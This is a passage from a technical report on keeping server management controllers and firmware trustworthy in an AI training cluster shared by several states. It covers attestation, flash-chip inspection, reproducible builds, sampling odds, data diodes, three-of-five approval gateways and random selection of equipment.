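Genuine firmware can still be unsafe. In his audit, Moore found an undocumented default key in one vendor's shipped firmware. The key was for SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network equipment, and it gave full remote administrator rights. A developer may have left it there by mistake, but a deliberate back door could look the same, and either would pass a signature check.

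Attackers have also put their own code into a vendor's product before the vendor signed it. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software. The company signed the altered updates as usual, so their signatures were valid, and about 18,000 customers installed them.

Private keys can also leak. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published keys it used to sign firmware. After such a leak, a signature proves only that the signer had a copy of the key. Ivanov's point about Supermicro's unchanged key is a milder version of the same concern.

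A government can order a company to sign software. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of the iPhone's software so that the FBI could guess the passcode of a dead gunman's phone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case when it found another way into the phone. The public knows about this order because Apple objected openly, but companies usually have to keep orders under national security law secret.

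This matters more to a consortium than to a company that runs its own servers. The firms that sign BMC firmware are mostly American, Taiwanese or Chinese. If a member state believes that another member could compel one of them, attestation offers it little reassurance, because firmware signed under compulsion would still carry a valid signature and its hash might be on the approved list. Some consortia might therefore want a say in who holds the signing keys, but someone would still have to inspect the code to learn what it does.

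### Reading the flash chip

An inspector can read the BMC's flash chip with outside equipment. The inspector cuts the server's power, clips a reader to the chip (or removes the chip from the board), copies its entire contents and compares them with the manufacturer's release. The BMC's firmware doesn't run during the reading, so an implant in it can't supply a false copy.

A flash reader working at 1 MB per second can copy the X13SEM-F's 64 MB firmware image in about a minute. Most of the effort goes into taking the server out of service, opening it and putting it back.

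Interpreting the copy takes more care. The code regions should match the release byte for byte, but every BMC also stores its own accounts, logs and network settings, which differ from machine to machine. An inspector who skipped this data would miss the planted file in Moore's case. Some boards have a second flash chip with a spare copy of the firmware, which the inspector also needs to read. The copy cannot reveal an implant that existed only in the BMC's memory, because cutting the power has already erased it.

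Trammell Hudson's implant, which sits between the flash chip and the BMC, would pass this test too. An ERoT could catch it if the altered data reached the ERoT before the BMC. It would miss a device fitted on the BMC's side of the ERoT, which could change the data after the check. Both conclusions are inferences from how the parts connect, and no published test seems to have checked them. Comparing photographs of the board with those of a known good one would be the more obvious way to look for an added part.

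Manufacturers increasingly encrypt their firmware, which makes the comparison less informative. Gazet and colleagues noticed at the start of 2020 that HPE's new iLO 5 releases, from version 2 onwards, were encrypted and that their analysis tools no longer worked. An inspector could still confirm that the encrypted bytes match HPE's release, but would need the key to see what the firmware does.

The researchers took about a week to get through the outer layer of encryption on HPE's iLO 5 firmware. The update program combined values inside the iLO 5 chip with a fixed pattern to unlock a private key, and that key unlocked the firmware. The researchers read the values from a controller that still ran an older version, using a flaw that Iooss had reported in 2018. HPE publishes the same file for all its customers, so the values must be the same in every iLO 5, and one old machine was enough to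 open the outer layer for all of them. Underneath was a second layer of encryption, which relied on an undocumented security processor in the chip.

They also showed that attackers could still tamper with these servers in the supply chain, using what they call "Frankenstein firmware", presumably a mixture of parts from different releases. The encryption had made HPE's firmware harder for outsiders to check without keeping attackers out, so a consortium could reasonably prefer suppliers that publish firmware in readable form.

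### Matching source code to the shipped firmware

Firmware in readable form is still machine code. Moore's audit shows that inspectors can now learn a good deal from it with the help of language models. But code converted back into C has lost its comments and most of its names, and a well-hidden back door would be easier to spot in the original source. An inspector who reads the source instead has to know that the shipped firmware was built from it.

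Britain spent about a decade on this problem. In 2010 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance examined its telecoms products. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British officials oversaw it. The staff had the source code but no reliable way to show that compiling it would produce the software running in British networks.

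The board's 2018 report described an attempt to fix this for four products. After much work by both sides, one could be built repeatedly from source into the version Huawei distributed, and no British operator was using that version yet. The board had been broadly reassuring in earlier years, but now offered only "limited assurance" that the risks were under control.

Its 2019 report blamed Huawei's build process, which used outdated tools, including some that gave different output from the same input. British officials also said they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects they found. Poor engineering had been enough to make a well-funded inspection fail, even though the supplier cooperated.

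The remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds can differ because compilers and packaging tools insert the build time or folder name, or add files in whatever order the disk returned them. Engineers have to remove each source of variation. The manufacturer's signature will always differ, since only the manufacturer can produce it, so inspectors compare everything else.

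OpenBMC is a good candidate for reproducible builds because its source is public and it uses the Yocto Project, a widely used set of tools for building small Linux systems, whose developers have worked for years on making builds reproducible. But servers run each vendor's own version, so a consortium would need NVIDIA's exact source for the release on its trays, including any unpublished parts, and a list of the tools and settings used to build it. It would be sensible to require these in the purchase contract, because Huawei's case suggests that making builds reproducible later takes years.

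Given that, each member state could build the firmware in its own laboratory and compare hashes with the others. A match would mean that the shipped firmware contains nothing beyond the agreed source, even if the vendor's build system had been compromised, as SolarWinds's was, or a government had pressured the vendor to add something. But a compiler can itself insert a back door, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984, so laboratories that all used the same bad compiler would produce the same compromised firmware. Using different compilers to build the compiler largely closes this remaining gap.

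Source code can be unsafe even when the build matches it. The OpenBMC flaws of 2026 had gone unnoticed in public code.

### How many controllers to check

Reading flash chips takes time, so inspectors will be tempted to check only a sample. Whether a sample is enough depends on how many implants there are.

Suppose a cluster has 5,000 compute trays, or 20,000 GPUs on NVIDIA's GB200 design, and inspectors read the BMCs of 1,500 trays chosen at random. The calculation is the same as for rerunning parts of a training run. Each BMC has a 70 percent chance of escaping the sample, so with k implants the inspectors find at least one with a probability of about

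P = 1 − 0.7^k

With ten implants this is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. With one implant it is 30 percent. (The exact figure for ten is very slightly higher, because the inspectors never read the same BMC twice.)

| Implants among 5,000 BMCs | Chance that 1,500 readings find at least one | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4,750 |
| 2 | 51% | about 3,900 |
| 10 | 97% | about 1,300 |
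| 100 | almost certain | about 150 |

These figures assume that an inspector always recognises an implant on the chip. If inspectors miss half of them, perhaps because the implants are hidden among the settings, the chance of finding at least one of ten falls from 97 to 80 percent, and the chance of finding a single implant falls to 15 percent.

Sampling therefore works well against a supplier or integrator that has tampered with a whole batch. If 2 percent of the machines had been altered, 150 readings would probably include at least one of them. Sampling works badly against an attacker who has picked a target, because that attacker may need only one implant to copy the weights or alter the run.

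Repeating the sample each month can still miss an implant. Checking a fresh random sample of 1,500 BMCs in each month of a three-month run would find a single implant with probability 1 − 0.7^3, about 66 percent, if it was there from the start and does not move. Skipping BMCs that have already passed would cover all 5,000 in four rounds, but an attacker who learned which ones had passed could infect those.

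The alternative is to read the firmware on every BMC. At half an hour per tray, which is a guess and may be generous, 5,000 trays take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten technicians. That is feasible once, after the machines arrive and before they start work. It is hard to justify during a run, because every tray a technician opens is out of service. The estimate also leaves out the HMCs and the network cards' BMCs, which have their own firmware.

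Attestation has no such limit, because software can request a signed report from each of the 5,000 BMCs in a few minutes and repeat this every day. A single altered BMC would stand out, as long as its root of trust works. If the root of trust has a flaw or somebody has stolen a signing key, the reports could be wrong on every machine at once, and only a physical reading would reveal it.

A workable plan would use each method where it is strong. Before the first run, the owner reads the flash of every BMC and records the BMC's root-of-trust certificate at the same time. During the run, the owner requests attestation from every BMC and restarts the BMCs from time to time to keep the reports recent. Technicians reread the flash on any machine that somebody has opened or that has gone offline without explanation, and on a random sample of the rest, to check whether the attestation reports are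 still reliable. Every round includes the BMCs of the storage servers and the head node, since there are few of them and an attacker with room for only one implant would probably choose one of them.

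## How could a multinational consortium keep any member from misusing the controllers?

Ordinary BMC security keeps out people who have no right to log in, but a consortium also has to guard against people who do. One member's administrator could use a valid password to copy a storage key or slow the run. A supplier could build a weakness into every server it ships, willingly or because its government orders it to. The state that hosts the site controls the building, the electricity and the entry visas of the other members' engineers.

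### What established practice covers

According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the two agencies published joint guidance in June 2023 telling BMC owners to change default passwords at once, give each administrator a separate account, put BMCs on their own virtual network and let only a few machines contact them. The agencies also recommended checking for updates monthly or quarterly and running sensitive work on servers that audit the firmware of both the BMC and the host. They warned that anti-malware tools and the host's own TPM attestation do not work against a compromised BMC. *CISA and NSA Help Organizations Secure Baseboard Management Controllers*, by CISA's coordinator for Oregon (Masse, 2023), also passes on the advice to treat an unused BMC as if someone may one day activate it.

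Moore ends his 2026 slides with six controls, in order of priority:

1. Turn off IPMI where the product allows it.
2. Turn off the channel through which the host can command its BMC without a login.
3. Give every device its own username as well as its own password.
4. Manage the devices only through Redfish.
5. Put each device on its own virtual network where the equipment allows it.
6. Use the BMC's dedicated network port instead of sharing the host's.

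A random username makes the 2013 password-code flaw harder to exploit.

Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, applies most of these measures. *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* (Chamorro and Weekly) describes how the company responded when a vendor warned it of critical flaws in its BMC software. Cloudflare found that some of its firmware versions were vulnerable and patched them. Its management networks are reachable only from inside each data centre, through intermediate computers that check who is connecting. Cloudflare also disables the default accounts, limits which programs on a host can contact the BMC, and logs every login, power change and firmware update. The logs showed no malicious activity.

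Cloudflare's administrators all answer to Cloudflare, which can dismiss them. The members of a consortium have no common employer, so the same measures are less effective against misuse.

| Measure | Against an outsider | Against a member's administrator | Against the supplier or the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate management network | Blocks most attacks | Little, because the administrator is already on it | Little, because the host's staff can reach the switches |
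| IPMI off, Redfish only | Removes the password-code flaw | A valid login still works | None |
| Host channel off | Stops a hacked host from commanding its BMC | Stops members who run only the hosts | Altered firmware could reopen it |
| Separate accounts | Makes guessing harder | Shows who logged in | None |
| Prompt updates | Close known flaws | Little | Give the supplier a regular way to install new code |
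| Logs | Help to detect break-ins | Work if the administrator cannot edit them | Work if copies leave the site |

Since 2025 several groups have studied how to protect AI sites from states and insiders together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes both in its threat model. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. It allows only people with the highest level of vetting to enter the protected areas unescorted, and requires at least two of them to be present at all times.

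Two approvers from one company are usually subject to the same government, which could put pressure on both. Thiergart and colleagues also have the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the site, and a consortium would have to decide which member's officer does this. They doubt that companies can vet staff well enough without government help, but in a consortium, a clearance from one member's government may worry another member.

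### A proposal for shared control

No public design for sharing BMCs among states seems to exist. The proposal below combines known parts, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes five member states and a cluster of 5,000 compute trays, or 20,000 GPUs, located in one of them.

As a first step, the consortium could turn off the controller functions that a training run does not need when the run starts. These include the remote console, virtual disks, firmware updates, changes of boot order and the creation of new accounts. The run does need temperature and power readings, fan control and a way to restart a frozen tray, so these would stay on.

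Any administrator could re-enable a disabled feature, so it would be safer to leave its code out of the firmware. OpenBMC's public source makes this possible in principle, and Chamorro and Weekly cite control over the firmware's contents as a reason Cloudflare moved to OpenBMC. NVIDIA would probably have to sign such a build for use on its trays. A tray that needed deeper repair would be taken out of the run before technicians reinstalled the full firmware.

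### Health data on a one-way link

Every member will want to monitor the machines, but no member should be able to control them alone. Read-only accounts look like a weak way to enforce that limit after IBM's 2026 flaw.

A one-way link, or data diode, lets data leave the controllers but physically prevents commands from travelling back. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the restriction holds whatever software runs on either side. FFI's *Information sharing across security domains*, a Norwegian defence research report, discusses such links alongside filters and manual review as ways to move information between networks with different levels of secrecy.

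Redfish needs traffic in both directions because the BMC sends readings only when they are requested. A collector computer inside the management network would therefore request the readings and send copies through the one-way link. It would send each copy more than once, because the receiver cannot request a lost message again.

Stolen data could also leave through the link. If 5,000 trays each report 20 readings of 16 bits every minute, they produce about 27 kbit/s before any repeats, slightly more than the 25 kbit/s that RAND's example would allow for a 2 TB model. A compromised BMC could hide data in the last digits of its temperature readings. The collector could round temperatures to whole degrees and report every five minutes, which would cut the flow to about 5 kbit/s and leave much less room for hidden data.

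Attestation is hard to do over a one-way link, because the member checking a device has to send in a fresh random number. Storing a list of numbers on site in advance would not work, since a device could sign answers to all of them before somebody tampered with it. The numbers would have to enter through the gateway that handles commands, but they are only 32 bytes each, so an attacker could do little with them.

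### Three approvals out of five

Under the proposal, a gateway would hold the BMC passwords in place of ordinary fleet management software, and it would act only when three of the five members agree:

1. An engineer files a request that states the exact command, the trays, the reason and an expiry time.
2. Each member's duty officer reviews it and, if satisfied, signs it with a private key kept in that member's own country.
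3. The gateway checks that three different members have signed exactly this request, and that nobody has used it before.
4. The gateway logs in to the BMCs, runs the command and records the answer.

Some devices accept only a single signature, and for those the members could share one key. Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. It hides the key s in a curve,

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where a and b are random, and gives each member one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, while two points leave every value of s equally possible. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.) Newer methods let three members produce a signature without ever bringing the whole key together. A shared signature does not show who approved, though, so separate signatures are better wherever the device allows them.

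Requiring more approvals makes the controllers harder to misuse but repairs easier to block. If k of the n members must approve, any k members can misuse the controllers together, and any n − k + 1 can block a repair. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each duty officer independently has a 90% chance of answering within an hour.

| Approvals required | Members needed to misuse the controllers | Members needed to block a repair | Chance that enough officers answer within an hour |
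|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 59.0% |

Requiring everyone's consent sounds safest, but it would leave the cluster without timely repairs two times in five and hand every member a veto.

Restarts need a lighter rule because, at the failure rate Meta reported, a cluster of this size would have about 11 hardware failures a day. The members could authorize the gateway in advance to restart any tray that the job scheduler has already marked as failed, up to perhaps 20 a day. The cap would keep an attacker from using the rule to stall the run, and a restarted tray would rejoin only after it passed attestation.

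The gateway is the weak point, since it is itself a server and may contain a BMC. Thiergart and colleagues ask for two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every connection between sites, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Two gateways in series would give similar protection. Having each BMC check the members' signatures itself would be better still, because a compromised gateway could not then forge a command. This would need new firmware, which no product seems to offer.

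### A common firmware build and shared logs

Requiring members to approve a command gives little protection if they do not know what software carries it out. Once every member has reproduced the agreed BMC firmware from its source code, each could sign it, and the servers would accept only a build with enough members' signatures.

Most servers currently use the manufacturer's key to decide which firmware to accept. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design, supports an owner's signature alongside the manufacturer's, and a consortium could ask for such a chip in its purchase contract. Until its servers have these chips, the gateway could refuse any file whose hash is not on a jointly signed list, though this would not stop someone who writes directly to the flash chip. NVIDIA advises buyers to ask how their vendors build, test and maintain BMC firmware, and to insist on standard protections against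 memory errors. Five governments asking together would have more influence than most customers.

Each member would also receive its own copy of the gateway's log through the one-way link. To make later changes visible, the gateway would chain the entries:

h_n = H(h_{n−1} ‖ entry n)

As in measured boot, each value depends on everything before it, so two members can check whether their histories match by comparing their latest values over the telephone. Cloudflare records logins, permissions, the interface used, power changes and firmware updates, which is a reasonable minimum.

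The log covers only what passes through the gateway. A technician could plug a laptop into the management switch and contact a BMC directly. The switches should therefore accept only known devices, and members should compare the log with other evidence, such as restarts that appear in the job scheduler's records but not in the gateway's log.

### Buying equipment that no member controls alone

Each member will suspect gateways and one-way links that another member supplied. Arms inspectors face the same problem when a state dismantles a nuclear warhead, because the state will not admit a device that might record secrets and the inspectors cannot rely on a device that only their host has handled.

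Norway and the United Kingdom began to work on this in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) calls it the first such research by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Their main product is an "information barrier", a detector that measures plutonium but shows only whether the ratio of two isotopes passes an agreed threshold. Each country built a prototype from one agreed design in 2009, according to the initiative's slides, *The United Kingdom* (2012). The design aims included the simplest possible solution, separate modules and cheap commercial parts (Hoibraten, 2011).

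Parties that design a device together must still decide who handles the finished device last. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that both sides will want to be the last to examine it in private. Their solution, developed at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, is random selection. The host checks several identical copies. The inspectors then choose one at random for use and take at least one other home, where they can test it however they like. The rest are stored as spares under both sides' seals.

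A consortium could buy ten identical gateways, put one into service and let the other members take three apart. Suppose a cheating member has rigged some of the ten without knowing which units the others will choose, and that inspectors recognise a rigged unit when they dismantle it.

| Rigged units among the ten | Chance that a rigged unit goes into service undetected | Chance that inspectors find a rigged unit |
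|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |

A member that cheats never has more than about a one-in-eight chance of succeeding, and at those odds it is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. That risk might deter a government that would lose its place in the project if caught, but one that expects to leave soon might still cheat.

The members also need a fair way to draw lots. Each could pick a secret number and send the others its hash. Once all the hashes have arrived, everyone reveals their number, and the sum decides which unit to take. The hashes prevent members from changing their numbers after seeing the others. If a member refused to reveal its number, the draw would leave that number out. Refusing could therefore slightly influence the result, so the log should record every refusal.

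The same draw would work for compute trays. The consortium would order a few dozen more than it needs, dismantle some and keep the others sealed as spares. This would probably miss a single rigged tray.

Experience with random selection is limited. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, the host insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, and Norwegian inspectors chose at random which seals to use. The UK–Norway Initiative found that this partly made up for the host's control, but the inspectors still had little confidence in the results. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method can become cumbersome and expensive, and slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory include advice to use it only when necessary. The consortium might therefore use random selection only for the few devices that protect all the others.

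Sharing equipment with the party under inspection can also save money. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civil nuclear sites, sometimes uses equipment that a plant's operator or government provides. Its slides list lower costs and less radiation exposure for inspectors among the reasons for doing so, and concern for the agency's independence as a reason against.

### An urgent GPU update in the middle of a run

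Suppose that six weeks into a three-month run, NVIDIA publishes a fix for a serious flaw in its GPU firmware. The times below are illustrative.

1. **Request (hour 0).** An engineer from one member asks to install the new version on all 5,000 trays within the next 24 hours. The request includes the hash of NVIDIA's file.
2. **Independent copies (hour 1).** Each member downloads the file from NVIDIA over its own connection and compares hashes. If one member has received a different file, the request stops there.
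3. **Test (hours 1 to 5).** Engineers from two members open the joint seals on two spare trays and install the update. They record the new firmware measurements that the GPUs report, and repeat a saved training step to see whether the result changes.
4. **Approval (hour 6).** Three members sign the request, which by now also states the expected measurements.
5. **Pause (hour 7).** The run saves a checkpoint and the members compare hashes of the weights. The operator stops all GPU work.
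6. **Installation (hours 7 to 9).** The gateway updates ten trays first, then the others. On each tray, the BMC passes the file to the HMC, and the GPU's own protections check NVIDIA's signature. The gateway then cuts the power, including standby power, and restores it.
7. **Verification (hour 9).** Each member sends in a random number, and the gateway hashes the five numbers into one. Every GPU signs a report that includes the combined number, so each member knows the report is fresh. A tray whose report does not match the spare trays stays out of the run.
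8. **Restart (hour 10).** The hosts load the checkpoint that the members agreed on. The gateway closes the update function, and the members compare the latest value of the log.

The run stops for about three hours and loses 60,000 GPU-hours. An operator working alone would lose nearly as much, because the installation takes most of that time. Joint approval also delays the fix by seven hours, during which training continues on GPUs with a known flaw. If attackers can reach the flaw only through a BMC, the gateway can block that route in the meantime.

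Sending the reports off site may be slow. If each takes 4 KB, 20,000 of them come to 80 MB, which would occupy a 27 kbit/s link for more than six hours. The members could keep verifying computers on site, chosen by the same random draw as the gateways, to check the reports immediately. The full set would then follow over the link for each member to check again at home.

Step 3 matters to the auditors who rerun parts of the training. If the new firmware changes how a GPU rounds its results, training steps run before and after the update will no longer match exactly, and machines that nobody had tampered with could look compromised. The log therefore has to show which firmware version produced each step.

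This procedure should catch an altered file, an older version in place of the new one, or an extra command that someone slips in during the maintenance window. It would not catch a weakness NVIDIA had put into the genuine update, because the members cannot build GPU firmware themselves, and all five would download the same file and find that it matched.

### The supplier's government

A dispute in 2025 shows how quickly this worry can become political. In May the US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced AI chips to include a way of verifying their location before export. Its supporters wanted to stop smuggling to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited the American calls for tracking functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back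 doors or ways to switch them off remotely, and argued that chips should never have them. There seems to be no public evidence of a back door in the H20.

Location checks need not give anyone control over a chip. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its built-in key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look nearer.

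A consortium might welcome a location check, because it would help to show that nobody had moved the racks to another country. If only the supplier or its government can run the check, one state gets information about a machine that several own, whereas all the members learn the same thing if each can send the random number used in the check.

If isolation keeps every outside signal from reaching the chip, a supplier cannot use a hidden remote off switch. A hidden function that waits for a certain date, or for a pattern in the training data, would still work. The members would be wise to reject any feature that needs regular permission from the supplier, such as a licence that expires.

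*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the related problem of building a data centre that rival states could all trust. It lists NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that could each introduce a weakness into the chips, and concludes that nobody yet knows what would give all sides confidence. Building such a data centre could take years of collaboration, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with untrusted chips. Random selection cannot remove the dependence on suppliers, because if a supplier has put the same weakness into every unit, the selected units will look the same as the others.

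Buying from suppliers in several countries helps with gateways and network equipment, where there are alternatives. Thiergart and colleagues ask for diverse suppliers "where feasible" and for other safeguards where the market offers no choice, which is mostly the case for large GPU clusters. They also say in the draft that owners should test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the chips block the host from protected memory and reject unsigned firmware. These tests check whether the protections work as advertised, but a chip with a hidden function could pass them.

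### The state that hosts the site

The host state can send police into the building, so it does not need a BMC login. Other members can make a secret intrusion harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras that watch the chips and the verification equipment, and inspections during construction to check for hidden rooms. A rule that two people must always be present would be more effective if they had to come from different members.

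To guard against a member openly seizing the machines, the consortium could split the key to the stored checkpoints in the same way as the signing key, so that the disks are unreadable unless three members take part. This protects only machines that are switched off, because running machines hold keys and weights in memory. The other members would therefore need a way to cut power to running machines quickly.

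Any single member should probably be able to stop the run, while restarting it should take three members. This rule would let one member delay everybody, but the others would see who did it and could resume from the last checkpoint, whereas they could not take back stolen weights.

### Collusion, unequal skill and secrets

Three allied members could approve any action without the other two. A consortium with an obvious bloc could require at least one approval from outside the bloc, but the two outsiders could then block every repair if both refused approval. Under either rule, all five members receive the log, so three colluding members could not use the gateway without the other two finding out. They would have to reach the controllers another way to stay hidden, such as through a cable inside the building.

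A member with few firmware specialists may approve whatever a stronger ally recommends, which in effect gives the ally two votes. Reproducible builds narrow the gap, because a small team can compile the agreed source code and compare hashes even if it could not find a subtle flaw in the code. Training also helps. In the 2008 and 2009 exercises, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, swapped roles with the United Kingdom and played the host, and the two countries later ran exercises for students from six countries. The members could also pay for a joint technical staff, although every government would want to know who employed the experts.

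Inspection can also expose secrets. An inspector who copies a BMC's flash chip gets its passwords and network settings, and someone who opens a tray could leave a device behind. Hosts therefore restrict inspectors. During the 2010 exercise, the British hosts gave the Norwegian inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. As a result, the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work on it or identify the routes by which material might leave. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes narrower inspections for data centres, in which inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

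An information barrier could let inspectors verify a controller's firmware without seeing its passwords. A jointly designed reader would copy the contents of the flash chip, compare the code with the approved build and the settings with an agreed list, and show only "match" or "no match". It would then erase its memory in front of both sides. The reader would have to be simple enough for every member to examine, and the members would choose each unit at random.
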